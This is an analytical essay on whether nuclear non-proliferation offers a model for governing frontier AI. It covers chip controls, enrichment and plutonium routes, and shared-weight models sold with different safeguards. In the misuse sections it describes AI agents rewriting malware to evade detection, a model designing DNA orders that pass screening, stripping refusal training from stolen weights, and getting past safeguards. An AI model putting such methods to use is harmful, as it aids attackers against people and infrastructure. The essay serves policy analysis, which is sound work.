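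This is a good argument against refusing to export anything, but it does not excuse the way Washington promoted the technology. In late 1955 the American government put on an exhibition in New Delhi with working models and a reactor diagram 30 feet high, and nearly two million Indians came. Lavoy says the United States also stimulated interest in nuclear technology in countries that had no nuclear program before, including Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan. Soviet competition may explain why Washington offered the technology, but Washington could have done less to create demand and more to enforce its own rules.

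The reply is also weaker against proposals for international ownership or a halt, because either would bind the other suppliers too. When a country acts alone, the strength of the reply depends on how good the alternatives are. Withholding an American model achieves little if a Chinese one of similar ability is free to download, but a supplier with a clear lead can still insist on conditions.

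## The case that nuclear power is the wrong comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear history is a bad guide to AI. They disagree with both the people who would repeat Atoms for Peace and the people who regret it, since both groups use that history as a guide. Michael Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Lauren Kahn is a research analyst at Georgetown University. They wrote the article for the online magazine AI Frontiers after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, held up the IAEA as an example for AI.

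Critics of the comparison argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and does not depend on a scarce input like fissile material. They also argue that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once.

### A technology with many more uses

The bomb matters more in world politics than any other use of nuclear fission. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and countries can get electricity in other ways. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to be useful across the economy, and expect many of its military uses to be in tasks such as helping officers make decisions. They worry that a nuclear framework would lead governments to focus on weapons when most of AI's benefits lie elsewhere.

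Economists call something this widely useful a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* gives the usual definition: such a technology keeps improving, spreads to many sectors, and yields its full benefits only when related technologies change along with it. Electricity and computers qualify, but aircraft engines, though dual-use, do not because they have a limited range of applications.

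Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that no separate "mode" distinguishes a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, while nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and harmful uses. They overstate the nuclear distinction when they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since it can also recover plutonium for power reactors.

David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that the IAEA already deals with a broad range of uses, including medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, which shows that one agency can handle variety. But a hospital's radiotherapy machine does not bring a country closer to a nuclear weapon, so the IAEA can promote it without much worry about proliferation. A frontier model that helps a hospital may also be able to help an attacker break into the hospital's computer systems.

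Because AI has so many uses, restricting it gives up more benefits, as O'Keefe conceded about chips. Access is also more valuable to a country that lacks it, so a supplier has more to offer in a bargain than Eisenhower did. The breadth of AI's uses is therefore a stronger objection to denying AI to other countries than to sharing it on conditions.

### Whether anything takes the place of uranium

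Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn expect the bottleneck that Belfield relies on to be temporary, because export controls give China a strong reason to learn to make its own chips. Smugglers have already taken many advanced chips past the controls, and better algorithms reduce the need for such chips.

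Many buyers may not need the best chips. If a free model slightly behind the frontier is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the frontier will not prevent most of the uses that governments care about.

China's experience supports both sides of this dispute. In *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, co-author of *Engines of power*, noted that the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had named computing power as one of its biggest bottlenecks. The chip shortage therefore mattered, but Ding thinks it also pushed Chinese companies towards smaller, more efficient models, many of which they released openly. This is the kind of substitution Horowitz and Kahn predict.

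The case for chip controls does not depend on chips being exactly like uranium. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues borrow only the logic of controlling a physical input. They accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the comparison, but they also count the need for finite physical inputs as a similarity. They say the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

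Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls can gain time, so the disagreement is largely about how much time they gain and how to use it. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes using this time, an "adaptation buffer", to prepare society for a capability before it becomes widely available. This goal is more modest than keeping the capability out of the wrong hands for good, and it does not require a permanent bottleneck.

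The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can also withhold a finished model, much faster than it can cut off a country's supply of chips. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Such an order is useful only while the model's owner keeps the weights secret.

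Even then, customers can copy some of the capabilities they pay to use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract the capabilities of one of its models and reproduce them in another model, a practice called distillation. The campaign needed only the model's answers, not its weights. By contrast, a utility does not learn how to enrich uranium by using reactor fuel.

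### Value that grows by degrees

Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn see the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much a first weapon matters. They compare AI to aircraft carriers and engines, whose value depends on how well they perform. A weaker model is still useful, and a country with a stronger one cannot assume it has won.

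Ding and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion from the history of electricity. Armed forces took decades to adopt it for communications, fortifications, transport and weapon control, and those with a strong civilian electrical industry behind them benefited most. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 and kept pace with Britain in submarines, but it could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain did because its electrical industry was weak. If AI spreads in the same way, a foreign army would gain little from a frontier model until its country had the engineers and companies to use it.

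In the podcast interview, Ding also doubted that a country could disable an adversary by being the first to automate cyberattacks. His example was Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges. The target was not connected to the internet, so the attackers needed someone there to plug in a device, and they built a replica of the site to prepare. Writing the software was a small part of the cost. He also said that AI will help defenders.

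By late 2026, AI had spread faster among hackers than electricity did among armies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone operators running campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Unlike electricity, a model can do some of the skilled work needed to use it. However, none of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. Attackers got a lot out of weaker ones, which fits the view that a model's value increases gradually with its capability. Ding's point about targets that are off the internet also still holds.

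Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, but call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". Leading developers now treat superintelligence as a policy issue. OpenAI, for example, proposed capability limits in November.

The argument about degrees is weaker against a comparison with Atoms for Peace than against one with the bomb, because critics of Atoms for Peace object to gradual steps towards a weapon. It also concerns rivalry between states, where it matters who is ahead. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for the job, so one that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after better models had appeared.

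### Whether serious misuse is hypothetical

Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the risk of AI teaching unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction deserved serious attention, but that it was uncertain whether the risk was real or "merely hypothetical". They added that training more physicists also makes such weapons easier to acquire, yet governments do not regulate physics degrees as they do weapons.

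Stewart (2023) wrote in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He concluded from nuclear history that governments act together only after they agree that a danger is credible and agree on what it is. This weakens the case for proposing a treaty today. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarizes his advice as identifying specific pathways to catastrophe first and designing controls afterwards.

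The best experimental evidence from 2025 favoured the sceptics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. The core workflow was completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and the models available that summer did not make up for the novices' lack of skill.

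That result may not hold for later models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, it said, "we cannot make that same assurance" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). Anthropic had blocked several requests, including one for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the blocked research was legitimate. Anthropic also said that no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons (Zimmermann, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological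 weapons*, 2026). Outside critics in 2025 therefore had little evidence to draw on.

Serious misuse of AI for hacking is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic linked one group of operations to Russian espionage. The operators' AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware, then rewrote it until it went undetected. In another case, suspected members of a criminal group broke into a software supplier and, in about 34 hours, took login tokens for more than 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are. But they show that serious misuse is now hypothetical at most for mass-casualty weapons, and Anthropic no longer rules out that its models could meaningfully help with those.

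### Which institutions to copy instead

Horowitz and Kahn would rather borrow from bodies that manage the safe use of widely available technology. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They point out that governments already have rules for most areas where people might use AI, from consumer products and bank loans to the testing of weapons. They think updating those rules is more practical than building a new agency, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from that task.

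Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, explain the appeal of two of these models. An approach like the FDA's would release AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments along the way. The ITU revises its radio rules at regular conferences, and a similar process would suit a technology that changes quickly. Afina and Lewis would also like an international body that gathers evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

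Klyman and Piliero would limit what governments do with AI, because they think the technology itself will spread. They cite the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres and required advance notice of some of them, but didn't restrict the ships themselves. Governments could similarly give notice of large training runs. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries are responsible for their companies' activities in space, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise developers.

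These regulatory models can be stricter than the nuclear one. The FDA can keep a drug off the American market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, a power the IAEA does not have over reactors. But aviation and telecommunications rules work largely because airlines and phone companies need to connect with everyone else, and a criminal with a copy of an AI model's weights has no such need. Product rules work well for a company selling a faulty medical chatbot but poorly for a government or gang that means to do harm.

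AI governance can draw on more than one model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) outlines a proposal for four kinds of institution: a scientific panel, a body for standards and monitoring, a program to widen access, and a joint research project on safety. The IAEA is a precedent for the monitoring, and its fuel bank is a precedent for the access program. Hatz finds that many researchers expect a similar patchwork of overlapping bodies.

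### What a comparison is for

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its main finding is that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for instance, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it. The 1946 plans also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

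Ding prefers electricity as a comparison, but he has also studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. His study, which is included in Hatz's review, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies takes a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. That is a useful warning for Klyman and Piliero, who want the United States and China to share AI safety technology, as the United States once shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

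This is a good but limited defence of studying nuclear history. Hatz selected works that engage closely with a nuclear case, so the sample naturally includes many people who found the comparison worthwhile. Most of the reviewed analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limitations. A lesson about secrecy can apply even if the technologies differ greatly, but a plan to ration chips as governments ration fissile material depends on chips being similar to that material in the respects that matter.

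### Disagreements that evidence could settle

No experiment can determine how much useful AI a country should give up to reduce the risk of a disaster, but several of the other disagreements are about facts. For example, researchers could repeat the 2025 laboratory trial with current models and include trained biologists, since Anthropic's concern now extends to sophisticated users. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, offers nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major attack using AI might happen. Only an attack would test those predictions and show whether the paper's understanding of the danger is correct.

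The dispute over scarce inputs is easier to check. Each time a frontier model gains a dangerous capability, researchers can measure how long freely downloadable models take to match it. They can also track whether developers without access to the best chips are falling further behind. A long or growing delay would support Belfield's case for chip controls, while a short one would support Horowitz and Kahn. On strategic value, Ding and Dafoe's theory predicts that armed forces will be slow to get the full benefit of AI, and that countries with weak AI industries will benefit less even with good models.

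## How far the civilian product is from the dangerous one

Much of the argument over the nuclear comparison is about how much work a buyer would have to do to turn a civilian product into a dangerous one. When a lot of work remains, a supplier can sell the product and watch for signs that the buyer is doing it. Selling a product that needs hardly any more work is close to selling the weapon.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, offers two ways to measure the gap. The cost of conversion is how hard it is to turn a civilian capability into a military one, counting further research, suitable hardware, testing and time. Distinguishability is how easily other countries can tell civilian use from military use. Slow conversion makes the two easier to tell apart because outsiders have longer to notice it. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, focused on military use, but both measures also apply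 to misuse by criminals and terrorists.

### The work in a batch of reactor fuel

Engineers have a standard measure of the effort that enrichment takes, which they call separative work. It depends on how much uranium a plant sorts and how thoroughly, whatever machines the plant uses. The calculation starts with a value function, which gives uranium a number according to the fraction x of it that is uranium-235:

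V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238, and it rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. A plant takes in natural uranium (the feed) and puts out two streams. One is the enriched product, and the other is a leftover that engineers call tails, which contains less uranium-235 than the feed did. Separative work is the total value that comes out minus the value that went in, with each value multiplied by the amount of material:

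separative work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235, the level weapons designers prefer, and leaves 0.3 percent in its tails. Once it has made all the 4 percent material it needs as an intermediate step, it has done about 66 percent of the separative work, and that material is ordinary reactor fuel. The share rises to about 90 percent at 20 percent enrichment and about 98 percent at 60 percent enrichment.

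These shares are for tails that contain 0.3 percent uranium-235 at every stage. If the tails from the later stages are instead as rich as natural uranium and count as fresh feed, the total work stays the same but more of it comes at the beginning. The shares are then about 74 percent at reactor grade, 92 percent at 20 percent and 98 percent at 60 percent. Either way, most of the work comes before the uranium leaves the civilian range.

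Enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238, and most of that removal happens early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. If no uranium-235 is lost, enriching to 4 percent removes more than 800 of the uranium-238 atoms and leaves about 168. At 20 percent only 28 are left, and at 90 percent there is less than one.

### Why a stock of fuel is still not a weapon

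A country could own a large stock of reactor fuel and still be far from having a bomb. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) can't power a nuclear explosion, so the country would have to enrich it further, and a country that buys its fuel abroad has no plant to do that. The supplier has done two-thirds of the separative work, but the last third needs the same kind of industrial facility as the rest. The country would have to build one in secret, or build one openly and explain why. Then it would have to design and make a device, which the separative work figures don't include.

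A country with its own enrichment plant, however, can make highly enriched uranium (HEU) with the same technology that makes LEU, which is why Ferguson, in *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs*, calls such a plant "a latent nuclear explosive material factory". Depending on the plant's design, switching to HEU could take as little as several days to a few weeks. While inspectors visit, the operators risk getting caught. But the government could expel the inspectors and carry on. Other countries would then know what was probably happening, but would have little time to respond.

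The size of a country's nuclear power program also gives outsiders a clue about its intentions. Ferguson estimates that making fuel at home generally isn't economical unless a country has more than about eight large reactors. An enrichment plant in a country with one reactor therefore warrants scrutiny, but it doesn't prove that the government wants weapons. The government may have a legitimate reason for building it, such as a fear that foreign suppliers will cut off its fuel.

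By Hickey's measures, imported fuel is a long way from a weapon. Converting it is expensive, requires a plant that inspectors can recognise, and produces material that they can test. An enrichment plant is much closer to a weapon, and the remaining distance depends mostly on how quickly other governments would find out and what they would do about it.

### Plutonium from power stations

The plutonium route is shorter because plutonium needs no enrichment once a reprocessing plant has separated it from a power reactor's used fuel. Ferguson writes that separated plutonium is directly usable in a weapon and that its owners should guard it as if it were one. Used fuel emits enough radiation to kill a thief, but reprocessing removes that protection.

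People in the nuclear industry have disputed whether plutonium from ordinary power stations is good enough for a bomb. Specialists grade plutonium by how much of it is plutonium-239. Other isotopes make up less than 6 percent of weapons-grade plutonium and more than 18 percent of reactor-grade plutonium. Many of these other isotopes split spontaneously, making a bomb more likely to go off too early and fall short of its intended yield. If that made reactor-grade plutonium useless for bombs, power stations would be considerably further from weapons than research or military reactors are.

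Ferguson replies that a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium would probably still produce some nuclear yield. He cites a 1997 statement by the US Department of Energy that this type of plutonium is weapon-usable. The department is responsible for the American stockpile and was in a better position to know than companies that sell reactors. The industry's argument is reasonable for governments that want a dependable arsenal, since they would prefer better material. It is much weaker for a government or group that would settle for an unreliable bomb, because even a smaller nuclear explosion than intended would be a catastrophe in a city.

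A country that has a power reactor but no reprocessing plant needs one more industrial step, reprocessing, to get usable plutonium from its used fuel. Once it reprocesses fuel, it only has to build the device.

### Who drew the nuclear line

Critics including Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between harmful and beneficial uses of nuclear technology, but a blurred one for AI. Röhrlich thinks this gets the nuclear history wrong. She argues that thresholds between harmful and beneficial uses "do not simply come with a certain technology" but result from political, legal and technical negotiation. She adds that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

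The separative work figures support her. The effort needed to enrich uranium doesn't jump at 20 percent, the legal boundary between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU). The amount of uranium a bomb needs falls steadily as enrichment rises, and at low enough enrichment a bomb is impractical, so physics can show roughly where a limit should go but not an exact percentage. A country that stops at 19.9 percent is within the legal limit but has already done about nine-tenths of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium.

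The line between acceptable and unacceptable enrichment depends even less on physics. Ferguson notes that governments have usually read the NPT as allowing enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards, although the treaty mentions neither. Argentina, Brazil and Japan, none of them nuclear-weapon states, have pursued one or both. Iran said it wanted a peaceful program like Japan's, but the IAEA and the UN Security Council found that it was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The machinery in such cases can be much the same, but the countries differ in their records and in how far others trust them.

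Röhrlich is right that people drew the nuclear line, but they based it on something measurable. An inspector can sample uranium, and two hostile governments can agree on what percentage of it is uranium-235, even if they disagree about what that percentage should mean. Critics of the comparison could fairly say that nuclear negotiators argued about where to set a limit on an existing scale, while AI doesn't yet have such a scale.

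### Three meanings of "the same" in AI

People often say that a useful AI model and a dangerous one are the same thing. They could mean that the weights are the same, so a hospital and an attacker can use the same files. They could mean that the skill is the same, as when the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both the person fixing it and the person breaking in. Or they could mean that the training is the same, so a developer who trains a generally capable model also gives it dangerous abilities unintentionally.

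Each of these claims leaves a supplier with different options. If the only overlap were in the weights, a company could train one model for the public and another for specialists. Separate models would not help much if the same skill served both civilian and dangerous uses, because the public model would need that skill to be useful. And if dangerous abilities come with general training, even a company that never wanted to serve security specialists could end up with a model that hackers would want.

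### One model under two names

The clearest case of shared weights is Anthropic's most capable model, which the company sells as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong model safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. Both have the same list price.

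When the safeguards flag a request to Fable, the system passes it to a weaker model in most applications. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explains on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that without the safeguards people could misuse the model "to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". Companies don't usually write this about something they sell to the general public.

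Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested the September version, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". The two products therefore differ only in the filters and access rules around the model, and a thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have the weights of Mythos 5.1.

Separated plutonium is a better parallel for a frontier AI model than reactor fuel is. The uranium in a fuel rod differs physically from the uranium in a bomb, and turning one into the other takes an enrichment plant. Separated plutonium could go into either a reactor or a weapon, so keeping it peaceful depends on who guards it. If governments applied this parallel literally, they would protect a frontier model's weights as they protect plutonium, whatever the owner was using the model for.

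Mythos's training still leads it to refuse many harmful requests, and Mythos 5.1 turned down malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic often had to use a version without refusal training to measure what the model could do for a determined attacker. Someone who stole the weights would have to remove that training, which takes some skill and computing power, but far less than making the model.

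The safeguards also barely reduce the product's performance for ordinary customers in many fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. This is good news for anyone who wants to share AI's benefits, because a supplier can block some dangerous uses without making the product much less useful. The close scores also confirm how much of the restricted model the public version contains.

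The civilian product and the dangerous one are not physically different, so Anthropic has to decide where the boundary lies, and it has moved it more than once. In July 2026 it began letting all users of Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and in September it extended this to Fable 5.1. In August it changed Fable 5's filter to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because the filter had been stopping too much legitimate work. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

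Röhrlich's point that thresholds are the result of decisions applies more strongly to AI than to uranium. Governments took years to negotiate the nuclear thresholds, but a single AI company can set its own in a few weeks, while its customers complain about false alarms. Deciding alone lets a company correct mistakes quickly, and the 85 percent cut suggests there were many to correct. It also means that no other country has agreed to the threshold or has any say when it changes.

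### How far one skill serves both sides

Computer security offers the most evidence on whether the useful and harmful skills are the same. Defenders and attackers do identical work until they find a flaw. The attacker then has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, while the defender writes a repair.

AI models do not always get better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic tries to use this gap by allowing Opus 5 to search source code for flaws while blocking the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute commercial software. Defenders generally have the source code for their own products, while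 attackers more often have only the compiled version.

The rule is sensible but imperfect. The source code of much important software is public, so attackers can submit it as easily as its maintainers can. Professional defenders also sometimes need exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a repair. Anthropic has a verification program for security teams because which of the two kinds of search a user runs doesn't reliably show whether they mean harm.

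In its biology testing, Anthropic assumes that beneficial and dangerous skills overlap. One of its exercises with Mythos 5.1 had a wholly beneficial aim, which was to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a strategy. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the expert teams, although those teams scored slightly higher overall and noticed some technical trade-offs that the model had missed.

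Anthropic ran this exercise as part of its weapons risk assessment, to find out whether people with general training could use the model to replace rare specialists. That can be tested about as well with a peaceful problem as with a hostile one. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This result would give an agriculture ministry a strong reason to buy access and a biosecurity official a reason for concern.

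### Abilities that come with general training

A nuclear supplier knows when it is making bomb material, because it has to keep enriching uranium after the fuel is ready. AI developers may not need an extra step to produce a dangerous capability. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Opus 5, a general-purpose model, for cybersecurity, and attributes whatever skill the model has there to "general capability gains". It gives a similar account of the cybersecurity skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

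Both statements are judgments about what probably happened, and neither covers Fable or Mythos. But later test results suggest the same thing. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September. Opus 5.5 also did better than Mythos 5.1 at rediscovering known vulnerabilities and designing proteins. Mythos 5.2 then surpassed both, scoring 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench.

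A restricted ability can therefore appear in a company's ordinary products within months, because the company keeps making them better at everyday tasks. The nuclear equivalent would be a fuel plant whose uranium became more enriched every year as a side effect of making better fuel. The operators would have to keep adding restrictions to a product whose purpose had not changed. Developers could also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is one way of trying to make a technology hard to misuse by design.

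If dangerous skill does come with general training, a promise to develop only civilian AI would give less assurance than a promise to make only reactor fuel. A government could keep its promise and still have a model that its intelligence services could use the same day. Hickey argues that foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications, make it hard for a country to show others that its purposes are purely civilian, because the models can easily be switched between tasks. A model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence reports, and one trained to help with medical diagnosis could help sort the wounded on a battlefield.

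### How capable the products on sale are

Critical is the top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

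GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release on 3 September, also describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before putting the model on sale. It also qualified its description of what Astra can do by saying that the model needs "the right tools and access".

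The biology results are less dramatic. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the leading specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, partly as a precaution, and says it falls short of the higher one.

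The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios disagreed about how useful it was. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists' median score was 2, which means the model gave information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of them considered it equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic had been more worried about the unrestricted form of an earlier model, Mythos 5, which it judged "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it did not cross the higher threshold either.

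Mythos 5.2 brought a modest improvement. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's findings quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents in detail, agrees that the model doesn't cross the higher threshold, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

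AI lacks an agreed measure like uranium enrichment. The 20 percent enrichment limit may be arbitrary, but everyone knows in advance what would breach it. Anthropic's higher threshold is clearly described in words, but a group of people at the company decides whether the description fits by weighing many tests. That might be the best anyone can do for now, but it would make a weak basis for a treaty, because a government that disliked the answer could always dispute the judgment.

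### Weaknesses in cryptography

A later case shows the overlap between useful and dangerous work more clearly. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing its own unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

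Searching for such weaknesses is a normal and valuable part of cryptography. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, reports improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so the company could describe both openly.

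The December findings concern cryptography that people depend on now, and the companies treated them very differently. They told the US government, restricted access to the results and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries. The same research that gives defenders an early warning would give an attacker a head start, without any further processing.

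The episode involved an unreleased model, so it doesn't show that paying customers can already break the internet's encryption. But both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests they don't expect the skill to stay in the laboratory. They also point out that American companies are not the only ones doing AI research, which implies that others may find the same weaknesses.

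The distance between this discovery and any harm is largely a matter of time. Someone else would have to find the weaknesses or steal the results, turn them into a practical attack and use it on a system that had not yet changed its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own change forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The defence is to finish replacing the vulnerable cryptography before anyone else develops an attack, and inspectors could do little to help with this.

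### What a model cannot supply

A good reply to all of this is that a model produces text and computer code and is not itself a weapon. Hurting people with a pathogen also requires materials, a laboratory, practical skill, a way to spread it and the wish to do so. Attacking a power company requires a way into its systems. On this view, people who worry about "the same artifact" mistake one ingredient for the finished thing, and governments should guard the other ingredients.

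The best support for this reply comes from biology, including the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. More recently, Anthropic had some of its staff scientists try to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory procedures and logistics. The model helped a good deal with the design, but it underestimated obstacles until challenged. People without the expertise to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward.

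Suppliers of materials can also act as a checkpoint. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would pass such screening and still work, and the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that the test is strong evidence about success in the real world. The result still suggests that screening is worth having, and that the companies doing it should expect customers with better help than before.

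In cybersecurity the reply is much weaker. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with a flaw, and the model can look for the flaw. OpenAI's condition about tools and access is a real limit when the target is well isolated, as the Iranian centrifuges were, but not much of one for the many organisations whose systems face the internet. The break-ins that Anthropic described in September needed no rare materials or special premises.

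Military uses fall in between. Hickey's conversion costs include combining a model with weapons or other equipment, testing it under military conditions and making it work with existing systems. An army still has to take these steps even if it downloads a better model. But it could use the civilian product largely unchanged for planning, translation or analyzing intelligence.

Intent is a different kind of obstacle to misuse. It distinguishes a peaceful government from a hostile one, and a research hospital from a terrorist group, but it doesn't make the product any safer. It can also change after the sale, as it did with some buyers of reactors, so a supplier that relies on its customers' intentions has to keep checking them. Whether inspectors or AI companies can detect misuse in time is a separate question.

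The reply is correct that a model is not a weapon, but neither is reactor fuel. Nuclear controls have worked to the extent that the remaining steps from civilian product to weapon were slow, expensive and visible. For a biological attack, some of the remaining steps are still difficult, although a laboratory is easier to hide than an enrichment plant. For hacking, they may take hours and leave nothing for a satellite or an inspector to see. Because the distance varies by use, a supplier might reasonably sell the same model with light conditions for one field and strict ones for another.

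The table lists what a malicious user would still need in each case, and who could notice or prevent the harm.

| What the user has | Steps left before harm | Who could notice or stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Imported reactor fuel, no enrichment plant | Obtain an enrichment plant, do the last quarter to third of the separative work, build a device | Suppliers of equipment, inspectors, foreign intelligence services |
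| Reactor fuel and an enrichment plant | Do the last quarter to third of the separative work, build a device | Inspectors, unless the government expels them |
| Used fuel from a power reactor | Obtain a reprocessing plant, separate the plutonium, build a device | Suppliers of equipment, inspectors, foreign intelligence services |
| Separated plutonium | Build a device | Guards and inspectors, with little time to act |
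| Hosted access to a model with full safeguards, for hacking | Get past the safeguards or the vetting, find a way into a target | The model's owner, the target's defenders |
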